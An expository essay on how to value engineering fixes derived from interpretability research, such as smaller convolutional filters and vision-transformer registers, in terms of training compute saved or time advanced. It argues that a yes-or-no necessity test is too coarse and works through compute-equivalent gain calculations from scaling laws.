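# Valuing engineering fixes from model analysis as compute saved or time advanced

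## Engineering fixes that come from studying a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing looks only at outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the 1980s and earlier, and uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the part that studies a network's internal mechanisms. Most interpretability research aims at explanation or safety, but sometimes it uncovers a fault or mechanism that suggests a better way to build or train a network. Engineers might have found the same improvement by trial and error, so it is hard to tell how much the analysis was worth.

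### Transformers, compute and loss

Most large models today are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (fragments of words or, for images, small square patches) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this as

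x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

and leave out normalization, an operation that rescales the vectors to a standard size and keeps training stable.

In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token available to it, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to average the values, applies one more linear transformation, and adds the result to the token's vector. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Because the weights must sum to one, a head assigns weight to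 some tokens even when none of them has useful information. Researchers call the tokens where this weight accumulates attention sinks.

Training means showing the network examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers it computes with, so that an error score goes down. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb for transformers is six FLOP per parameter per training token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

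The error score, called the loss, is usually the cross-entropy for a language model. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.9, the perplexity is about 18.

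A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes in order to predict the loss at a given compute. One usual form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. The exponent α tends to be small. With α = 0.05, a value picked here only for illustration, doubling the compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving that part takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. So a change in architecture that lowers the loss a little can be worth a great deal of compute, and the curve is what lets one convert the first into the second.

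### Observation, diagnosis, change

An analysis-derived fix is a change to a model's architecture, training or deployment that comes from studying the model's internals. Researchers observe something inside the model, diagnose what it means, and choose a change based on that diagnosis.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives an early and unusually clear example. Zeiler and Fergus studied the image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues had published in 2012, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. They projected the activity of its inner layers back onto pixels to see what each part responded to. The first layer's filters were a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and the second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing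 to the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step, which was 4 pixels. They cut the stride to 2 pixels and the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7. On the ImageNet benchmark, the network's five best guesses then missed the correct label for 16.5 percent of validation images, down from 18.1 percent in their replication of the old design.

The fix may not account for all of those 1.6 points. The new network also had dense connections in three middle layers where the original had sparse ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues had used sparse connections because they split their network across two graphics cards, and the idea of undoing that didn't depend on a visualization. Zeiler and Fergus also resized some layers by trial, with no observation or diagnosis to guide them. Enlarging the three middle convolutional layers reduced the error further, to 16.0 percent.

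The same chain appears in transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that DINOv2, a strong image model, did badly when combined with LOST, a method that finds objects in pictures from a model's internal features. About 2 percent of DINOv2's patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, mostly in uniform background areas. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens, which identified a token's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent for outliers. On a benchmark of aircraft types, which requires information about the whole image, the classifiers scored 79.1 percent with outliers and 17.1 percent with ordinary tokens. They concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They therefore added a few learnable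 tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead. The model discards the registers at the output.

The outliers disappeared. DINOv2's object discovery score, measured with LOST on the VOC 2007 benchmark, rose from 35.3 to 55.4, while its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 percent. Valuing the fix by classification accuracy alone would therefore miss its much larger benefit for object discovery. That benefit did not extend to OpenCLIP, another of the three retrained models, whose object discovery score dropped slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

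A fix can work even if part of the analysis behind it is wrong. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced several of the original findings. But it also found long-vector tokens in smaller models, where the original account had tied them to large ones, and artifacts in attention maps that did not correspond to long vectors. These results qualify the original observation, but the registers are as useful as before.

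In one case from language models, the link between the diagnosis and the gain looks weaker. Sun and colleagues described in 2025 a "curse of depth", in which the deeper layers of a transformer contribute less to the output than the early ones, and they traced it to normalization. Their remedy multiplies the normalized vector in layer l by 1/√l, so layer 16, for example, receives a vector a quarter of the usual size. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training small language models, adopts both the explanation and the remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports the observation with controlled experiments and offers a mechanism, in which the variance of the vectors grows through the stack until very deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) measured how much models use their later layers and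 found no discernible benefit from the rescaling, which seemed if anything to concentrate the computation earlier. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that models with the remedy get worse beyond 96 layers. If a rescaled network of moderate depth still trains better, the gain is real, but it is no longer clear that the diagnosis explains it.

A fix can change how a model is trained instead of its architecture. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists early attempts to use attention patterns to shape the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs.

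The value of an analysis depends heavily on whether it came before the fix. Sometimes the analysis suggested the change, and sometimes engineers found the change by trial and somebody later worked out why it helped. An explanation that arrives after a change is in use cannot have saved compute in finding it or made it available sooner. It may still help engineers see where else the change would work, in which case the second use is the one to value. Registers are a mixed case. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that Burtsev and colleagues proposed the same mechanism in 2020, under the name Memory Transformers, and improved machine translation with it. The analysis of vision models came three years later, but it preceded the use of the tokens in those models and supplied the reason to add them. Papers tend to put the motivation before the method whatever order the work was done in, so a paper's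 layout is weak evidence about which came first.

### Decisions that would not have been taken otherwise

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), tries to say when interpretability has had a practical effect. It calls interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. It defines actions as human decisions made in response to those insights "that would not have been taken otherwise".

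They then grade such work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a vague remark that the result could inform safety research to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested hypothesis to systematic evaluation. Early work that described a transformer's feed-forward layers as a kind of key-value memory rates low on both because it recommended no particular action, while the methods for editing facts in a model that later built on that idea rate high.

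The filter change of 2013 and the registers of 2023 would also rate high on both concreteness and validation. Neither rating would change if another group, sweeping through filter sizes without any theory, had been a month away from the same settings. Orgad and colleagues stress that actionability is a matter of degree, but they grade only those two dimensions. Their definition treats the counterfactual as a yes-or-no question, and they give no way of measuring it. The closest they come is asking researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary baselines such as prompting or fine-tuning, and to count only the gain over those baselines. That comparison is worth making, but it shows which tool works better today and leaves open what the engineers would have done without the analysis, and when.

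They do claim that architectures now improve largely by trial and error, and that interpretability could reduce the labour and compute this takes by narrowing the range of plausible modifications. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that without understanding, the development of better models "is reduced to trial-and-error". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of a leading interpretability researcher's thinking, describes a future in which engineers design systems deliberately because they know why the systems work. None of these works estimates how much trial and error such understanding would replace.

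### Who wants a number

Researchers who worry that interpretability could speed up AI development also need this estimate, and they hope it is small. Nate Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), supports interpretability but asks researchers to keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance what AI systems can do. Shovelain and Mckernon raise a similar concern in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). People disagree about whether interpretability has advanced capabilities much, and they tend to describe the effect in words rather than numbers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which looks at a language-model architecture called Hungry Hungry Hippos, concludes that the papers it discusses will probably not shorten AI timelines "much", but still takes the example as a reason to be more careful about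 publishing. A researcher deciding whether to publish would want to know whether "much" means a day or a year.

The other group has to decide whether to pay for the research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) reports a common objection that, at this early stage, gathering evidence messily is more cost-effective than stopping to look for deeper theories. Potts disagrees and points to cases where analysis led to better models, including the filter change and the registers. But a sceptic can accept all these cases and still argue that experiments would have produced the same improvements at lower cost. There may also be fewer such cases than one would like. Orgad and colleagues report that Mosbach and colleagues found in 2024 that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but most of the citations don't credit them with any change to training,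 architecture or evaluation.

A large effect is a reason for a funder to spend more and, for Soares, a reason to publish less. Both need to know the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the analysis. That difference can be measured as compute saved or time advanced. Compute saved is the additional computation it would have taken to reach the same performance, or to find the same fix, without the analysis. Time advanced is how much earlier the fix came into use than it otherwise would have.

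## Why asking whether a fix was necessary tells too little

People who doubt that interpretability has helped engineers tend not to ask how much compute or time it saved. They ask whether engineers would have found the fix anyway. This is the necessity test, the yes-or-no question whether a fix would have stayed undiscovered forever without the analysis. The argument that rests on it runs roughly as follows:

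1. A contribution counts only if the result would not have come about without it.
2. Tuning, which means trying many variants of a model and keeping the ones that score better, would eventually have found nearly every useful change.
3. So the analysis contributed nothing, or close to nothing.

The second premise may well be true of most fixes, but the conclusion also depends on the first, which gives strange results whenever two people could find the same thing.

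### Two finders and no credit

Suppose an analyst at a company studies an image model's internals, sees that its filters are too coarse, and proposes smaller ones in March. That same week, a tuning team unaware of her work finishes a sweep over filter sizes and arrives at the same setting. The company adopts the setting and saves a tenth of its training compute from then on.

The team would have found the setting without the analyst, and she would have found it without the team, so by the first premise neither contributed anything. Yet if both had been absent, the company would still be using coarse filters. Philosophers call an outcome with two sufficient causes overdetermined. Such outcomes are a standard problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

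The test correctly gives zero for each fix taken alone, because the company would have lost nothing by going without one if it still had the other. A measure of time advanced would also give zero here. That doesn't mean the company could have done without both. Dividing the credit between the two fixes is a separate problem from measuring what either one changed.

Now suppose the tuning team would have finished in September. The analyst's work brings the fix forward by six months. If the company uses 10²⁴ FLOP a month on training, having the fix six months earlier saves 6 × 10²³ FLOP, before counting the compute for the sweep. Her work still scores zero on the necessity test because the team would have found the fix without her, and it would score zero even if the team had needed six years.

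Such cases aren't exotic. Simultaneous discovery is common in the history of science, and the registers of 2023 had a forerunner in machine translation.

### What "eventually" leaves out

The second premise is plausible largely because of the word "eventually", which sets no limit on time or compute. Without those limits, a sweep will get through every setting on its list. But with unlimited time, analysts would presumably also have worked out most of the changes that tuning found first, so by the same reasoning tuning contributed nothing either.

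The premise becomes checkable once it has a date. If tuning would have found a fix eight months later, the analysis was necessary under a six-month deadline but not under a one-year deadline. People who use the argument rarely state the deadline, and the verdict leaves out the eight months, which is what a funder would want to know.

A sceptic can also argue for the second premise from the "Bitter Lesson" of Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher. Potts summarizes it as the claim that scaling up simple systems always beats customizing them with human knowledge. The sceptic can infer that changes inspired by analysis will stop mattering as models grow. Potts replies that such changes need not be customizations in that sense, and gives the example of positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in a transformer's input sequence. Researchers studied the limits of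 absolute encodings, which tie the signal to a token's absolute position, and replaced them with schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling the old scheme would not have sufficed. This fairly answers someone who thinks scale alone is enough, but it leaves open whether a sweep over alternative encodings would have led to the same result.

Potts also counts as interpretability the informal, improvised study of models that engineers do as they work. By that definition, hardly any tuning happens without analysis, so "without the analysis" means little unless we specify which analysis to remove. It could be a single paper or the whole practice of looking inside models. The less we remove, the more likely it is that someone else would have supplied it. To value one fix, it makes sense to remove only the study that led to it.

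### The dispute over capabilities

The necessity test comes up most often in arguments about whether interpretability speeds up AI development. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post by plex, compares the field to the American space programme, whose rockets had obvious military uses. It suggests that seeing partway into neural networks would let AI companies notice where their models are inefficient. It cites Hyena, a proposed substitute for attention, as support. Attention needs a lot of compute on long inputs because the amount grows with the square of the input length. Hyena's developers wrote that evaluation on "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" had helped inform designs of this kind.

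An early commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* rejected its premise. They did not think anyone had so far used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", and added that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. Another commenter offered to bet against this, saying that Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning and had probably improved many decisions about capabilities. They compared his work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the field's best contributors like, though nobody could name a result it produced.

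The first commenter answered that direct usefulness differs from a diffuse public good, which is very hard to attribute. They also doubted that the diffuse benefit was large, because the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and they asked for an example. Someone then asked how confident they were that they would know if interpretability lay behind some of the improvements in training, and mentioned Hyena again, along with steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour). The first commenter had not looked closely at Hyena but expected papers of its type to disappoint. Steering based on interpretability did not seem obviously more useful to them than other kinds of steering.

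Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "major counterfactual contribution", which combines the question of whether an improvement would have come anyway with the question of how large it was. Somebody who thinks interpretability has produced several small improvements, each a few months early, could agree with both the sceptic's sentence and the reply. Later in the exchange, the sceptic wrote that interpretability would probably start to help capabilities as it improved, but that they were unsure whether it would help more or less than working on capabilities directly. The necessity test can't answer that question because it is about amounts.

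The record so far is also too thin to support firm conclusions. In the discussion under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant pointed out that so few advances in capabilities last that each case carries little information, while a single one inspired by interpretability could matter a great deal. People there named four lasting changes to network structure: attention, residual connections (which add a step's result to its input), better positional encodings and layer normalization. With so short a list, a run of failures is weak evidence. If, for illustration, 2 percent of the changes suggested by analysis were major, a set of twenty proposals would contain no major one about two times in three.

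The necessity test can mislead a researcher who is deciding whether to publish. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also expects that a field successful enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe. If publishing such an improvement brings it forward by two years, there are two fewer years to prepare, which is the harm Soares has in mind. Someone applying the necessity test would miss this harm and conclude that publishing is harmless because others would eventually have found the improvement.

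Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took up the same decision in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which they wrote partly because of worries that interpretability had contributed to the Hungry Hungry Hippos architecture. They argue that there is no general answer, and that the decision depends mainly on how easily the work advances alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relative to how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They recommend widely publishing work with little potential to advance capabilities, and at first showing the rest only to a few trusted people and organizations. Applying their rule requires at least a rough estimate of how much the work would advance capabilities.

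### Influence that leads to no particular fix

The claim about Olah is hard to evaluate with any measure. If his articles changed how thousands of engineers picture a neural network, some of them probably made better choices as a result, but nobody can list those choices. There is no single change to revert and no date on which it came into use. In principle, there is an answer to how much later today's models would have arrived without his articles, but estimating it would mean guessing what all those engineers would have read instead.

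The tuning team is also a less independent comparison than it looks, because the influence of analysis is diffuse. A team can't sweep over everything, so it chooses which settings to try based on some idea of what matters in a network. If that idea came from earlier analysis, part of what tuning would have found depends on analysis too. This is another reason to remove only the one study from the comparison and leave the team with whatever it had learned from the rest of the field.

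Anyone valuing one fix should therefore leave out diffuse influence and say so. The resulting figure is a lower bound on what the analysis was worth only if that influence was good, and a persuasive but wrong picture of how networks work can lead people to make the wrong changes. The sceptic in the forum exchange made a different point, that work with large but diffuse benefits tends to attract too little support. If so, a funder who pays only for traceable fixes will make the shortage worse.

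### Slower, but not impossible

The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from *From Insights to Actions* (2024), in which Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied how interpretability and analysis papers affect research on natural language processing (NLP). They built a network of 185,384 papers from those published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences, plus the works these papers cite and the works that cite them. They used a classifier to predict each paper's research area from its title and abstract. They also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, of whom 61 percent did not work on interpretability.

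Respondents to the survey rated two statements from 1 to 5. One was that the past five years of progress in NLP "would not have been possible" without findings from interpretability and analysis, and the other was that it would have been slower. Most agreed with "slower" but not with "not possible", so they credited interpretability with speeding up progress without considering it necessary.

Respondents who do interpretability research, read a lot of it or often use its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better. They may also have the average paper in mind, while outsiders mostly come across the famous ones.

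Among respondents outside interpretability, 65 percent said interpretability changes their mental model of what language models can and can't do, and 60 percent said it gives them research ideas. Only 9 of the 138 said it does not affect their work. These answers support the claim that interpretability has a widespread, diffuse influence, though they can't show that this influence led to better models. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents rated interpretability least important to the engineering of large language models, where changes to architecture and training mostly belong. For that area, 31 percent called it unimportant and 47 percent called it somewhat important.

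The citation evidence is also mixed. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited works, and more than a third of them proposed new methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, 22 were strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper, but the researchers still conclude that highly influential work probably isn't driven by interpretability findings. They identified strong influence using an automatic label in the Semantic Scholar database, which doesn't show whether a method would have existed without the paper it cites.

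These results cover much more than fixes derived from model analysis. The study counts any work that deepens understanding of how NLP systems behave, including datasets that test models for stereotypes, so many of the new methods did not come from examining a model's internals. It also leaves out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. PhD students made up 41 percent of the respondents, and only one respondent was a practitioner rather than a researcher or student. The survey deliberately left "progress" undefined and had no question about how much slower progress would have been.

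### When necessity is the right question

Sometimes a yes or no answer is enough. Suppose a company will start a large training run on 1 June and can't change the architecture afterwards. An analyst finds a fix on 1 May. If tuning would have found it on 20 May, the run would have included it anyway. If tuning would have found it on 1 August, the run would have gone ahead without it. All that matters is whether tuning would have found the fix before the run started. Answering that still requires estimating when tuning would have found it, and the answer applies only to this run. By the next run, in December, the fix would have been ready in either case.

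The other case is a fix that search could not have found. A sweep tests only the options on its list and keeps only those that raise its score. Registers, for example, helped DINOv2 far more with object discovery than with ImageNet accuracy. A team that tuned for ImageNet accuracy alone might have tried registers, seen almost no gain and dropped them. With more time, it would have run more sweeps against the same score. The analysis gave a reason to look at a different score, so it may be fair to say that tuning for ImageNet accuracy would never have led to the fix. Another group that cared about object discovery might still have tested registers, so the claim applies to one search and not to the whole field.

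People disagree about how common this second case is. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique mainly of the field's value for safety, holds that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. Richard Ngo replied that this is the wrong way to reason about novel research, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. If Ngo is right, a list of what tuning could have tried, written after the analysis, will tend to include options that nobody would have thought of before it, which makes the analysis look less necessary than it was. But his argument is about what research might do. To credit the analysis with a particular fix, somebody still has to show that people had not already thought of that option.

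### The objection from false precision

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the analysis, so saying that a fix came 4.3 months early would claim knowledge that nobody has. The estimate can instead be a range that includes zero, such as "between zero and eight months". A sceptic may still prefer the yes-or-no question, but "the analysis made no difference" is a stronger claim than the range, because it picks one value from it and rules out the rest.

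For some fixes, there is also a real chance that nobody else would ever have found them. The average delay is then infinite, so the estimate should state that chance separately. For example, it could give a delay of zero to eight months if someone else would have found the fix, and a 5 percent chance that no one would have.

The objection is partly right, because readers tend to remember the middle of a range and forget its ends, and to repeat a number without the assumptions behind it. Some ranges will also be too wide to be useful. A funder learns very little from an estimate that a fix came between zero and ten years early. But if the range is zero to three weeks, a researcher in Soares's position would know that publishing the fix can't have sped up progress by years, and a funder would know not to count on a large return from it. The necessity test might give the same "no" in both cases.

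## Measuring a fix by the training compute it replaces

Zeiler and Fergus reported their filter change as a drop in classification error, while Darcet and colleagues reported the benefit of registers mostly as a rise in an object discovery score. To compare such results, we can ask how much more training compute the old model would have needed to do as well as the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They used it for techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but it works for changes to architecture and training too. The calculation has four steps:

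1. Train a model without the fix, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the fix, using the same compute, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the model without the fix would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result, written m, is the compute-equivalent gain.

If m is 5, the old model would need five times the compute to match the new one.

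The second step requires equal compute, which isn't always the same as an equal number of training steps. Suppose a model with the fix matches an old model trained with 1.11 times the compute of an ordinary run. If the fix also makes each training step use 3 percent more compute, m is 1.11/1.03, or about 1.08.

Both models should also be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the compute between model size and training data would have given better results. If the old models used their compute badly, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and m comes out too high. Davidson and colleagues found this problem in their own estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They compared two sizes of Google's PaLM model, but the larger one was trained on too little data for its size, so they overestimated the gain.

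The third step is usually the hardest, because C′ belongs to a model that nobody has trained. Sometimes existing models give a lower bound. On a set of mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion when a second model, a verifier, chose the best of the smaller model's 100 attempts at each problem. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26. Few architecture changes let a small model beat one that much larger, so for a modest fix, one has to estimate C′ from a scaling law.

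### A gain that depends on compute

A single multiplier can describe a fix only if the fix saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function, f(C), such that the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). The value of f at a particular C is the CEG multiplier. If f is constant, an experiment on small models also gives the multiplier for large ones. If f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and small experiments can give the wrong multiplier for large models.

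For a scale-dependent fix, the four steps and the CEG function also give different answers. Suppose f is 2 at 10²² FLOP and 4 at 4 × 10²² FLOP. A developer who uses 10²² FLOP on the old method can switch and get the same performance with half the compute, so the multiplier is 2. Another developer uses 10²² FLOP on the new method. The old method would need 4 × 10²² FLOP to match that model, so the four steps give 4. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and call both definitions equally valid. Anyone who quotes a multiplier for a scale-dependent fix should therefore say which method used the stated compute.

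The multiplier also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used to measure the gain. For registers, the obvious choice is the same vision model without them. But if another remedy for the same fault was available, engineers would probably have used it instead, so the analysis added only the difference between the two. Suppose the fix has a multiplier of 1.10 over the unrepaired model and the next-best alternative has 1.08. If both are constant, the fix has a multiplier of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.02, over the alternative.

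### From a drop in loss to a multiplier

In the scaling law L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), E is the irreducible loss and the rest is the reducible loss, R. For the old method,

R = A · C^(−α)

Let R₀ be the reducible loss of the old method at compute C, and let R₁ be the lower value that the fix gives at the same compute. The old method reaches R₁ at some larger compute C′, where

R₁ = A · C′^(−α)

Dividing the equation for R₀ by this one removes A:

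R₀/R₁ = (C′/C)^α

Since C′/C is m, raising both sides to the power 1/α gives

m = (R₀/R₁)^(1/α)

For small cuts, m is roughly 1 plus the fractional cut divided by α.

If a fix cuts the reducible loss by 1 percent, R₀/R₁ is 1/0.99. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for their own transformers, which makes the compute multiplier m about 1.11. They give 0.154 for the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which makes m about 1.07. The larger exponent gives the smaller multiplier because compute then lowers the loss faster, so less compute is needed to replace the fix. The gap widens for larger improvements. A 10 percent cut gives a multiplier of 3.1 with the first exponent and 2.0 with the second.

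The exponents 0.093 and 0.154 come from models of different sizes, trained on different text with different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), so they should not be treated as two estimates of one constant. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion. Someone valuing a fix should ideally use an exponent from runs with the same data and tokenizer as the comparison that gave R₀ and R₁.

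The formula gives the multiplier at the compute where those two losses were measured. If the fix cuts the reducible loss by 1 percent at every scale, m stays the same. If it cuts the loss by a fixed amount, say 0.01, m rises with compute, because the same cut is a larger percentage of R as R shrinks.

### Errors in the irreducible loss

Papers usually report the whole loss, so one has to subtract E to get R₀ and R₁. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it with the same curve fit that gives the exponent, and their estimates differ. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 and cite other estimates from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of this spread is expected, because E reflects how unpredictable the text is, and the groups used different text.

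Suppose a fix lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.49 at equal compute. If the irreducible loss E is 1.69, the reducible loss falls from 0.81 to 0.80, or about 1.2 percent. If E is 1.90, it falls from 0.60 to 0.59, or about 1.7 percent. With an exponent of 0.154, the compute multiplier is 1.08 for the lower E and 1.12 for the higher one. The change in E alone therefore raises the estimated gain from 8 to 12 percent of the run's compute.

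The exponent and E are linked, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot, set aside five outliers, and fitted the formula again. That formula treats model size N (in parameters) and training data D (in tokens) separately:

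L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

When compute is split optimally between N and D, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −pq/(p + q), so α is pq/(p + q). Hoffmann and colleagues' values give an α of 0.155 (0.154 with the rounding in their published paper) and an E of 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit gives an α of 0.178 and an E of 1.82. They attribute most of the difference to the original fitting program stopping its search too early, which one of the lead researchers on the original work confirmed.

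For the drop from 2.50 to 2.49, the old E and exponent give a multiplier of 1.084, and the new ones give 1.086, because the two errors in the old values almost cancel. Combining the new E with the old exponent gives 1.10, and combining the old E with the new exponent gives 1.07. For a small improvement, the multiplier depends only on how steeply the loss falls with compute near that point, and two curves fitted to the same data have similar slopes there even when they level off at different losses. It is therefore safer to take both numbers from one fit than to pick the best published value of each.

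This protection weakens near the end of the curve. For a drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.99, the old fit gives a multiplier of 1.24 and the new fit gives 1.37. Large, well-trained models have losses in this region, so the multiplier is least certain for the most expensive runs.

### Two readings of the same multiplier

Josephson (2025), in the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, explains that a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2 lets a developer reach the same loss with half the compute. Equivalently, it makes a given amount of compute as effective as twice that amount. For a CEG of m, the share of compute saved at equal performance is 1 − 1/m, and the extra effective compute from the same actual compute is m − 1. When m is 1.11, these are 10 and 11 percent, so it hardly matters which one a report uses, but when m is 10, they are 90 and 900 percent.

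The choice between them depends on what the developer does with the saving. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that gains in efficiency end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", because a more capable model is worth so much. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* supports a similar view with the history of hardware. The cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, yet spending on computers grew from a negligible share of US economic output in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. Hardware opened up many new uses over those decades, so this is only loose evidence about how one company would respond to one fix.

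If Amodei is right, m − 1 is the right measure for large AI companies. Suppose a company has 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and finds a fix with a multiplier of 1.25. It could train the model it had planned and save 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it uses the whole budget instead, it gets a model that would otherwise have taken 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fix replaces 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The fix was presumably worth less to the company than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the company could have bought that much extra compute before it had the fix and chose not to. Once it had the fix, it could have saved 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but chose the better model instead, so the improvement must have been worth at least that much. The value therefore lies between these two figures. For a multiplier of 1.25 they are close together, at 20 and 25 percent of the budget, but for a multiplier of 10 they are too far apart to be of much use.

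This argument assumes that the company could have bought more compute at the same price. If it already had every chip it could get, it might have paid for more, so the upper limit no longer holds. If the fix leads the company to raise its budget, the lower limit should use the budget it would have had without the fix, and the upper limit should use the new one.

### How large multipliers tend to be

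Amodei also writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many compute multipliers, frequently small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while very large ones of about 10. For each size, the table shows the two readings and the cut in reducible loss it would require under the two exponents above.

| Multiplier | Saved at equal performance | Extra effective compute at equal spending | Loss cut needed, α = 0.093 | Loss cut needed, α = 0.154 |
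|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 20% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 900% | 19.3% | 29.9% |

A fix that cuts the reducible loss by 1 percent is smaller than Amodei's typical small improvement, but it may still be worth having. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiplier of 1.07 corresponds to 7 × 10²³ FLOP of extra effective compute.

Amodei's figures come from experience inside a company, and he gives no list of improvements or data that others could check. His multiplier is also broader than the CEG. In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach a given score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He includes better ways of running a model on existing hardware, which can save money without reducing the number of operations.

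### When the improvement is a benchmark score

Many fixes matter because they improve performance on a particular task, even though they may barely change the loss. Their CEG can still be estimated by fitting a curve of benchmark score against training compute for models that lack the fix. C′ is the compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score. Davidson and colleagues recommend using at least three sizes of model for the fit. In one case they had only two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores on a question-answering benchmark differed by 15 points for an estimated tenfold difference in compute. A more elaborate way of running the model as an agent had raised the score by 39 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400, an estimate they call very uncertain.

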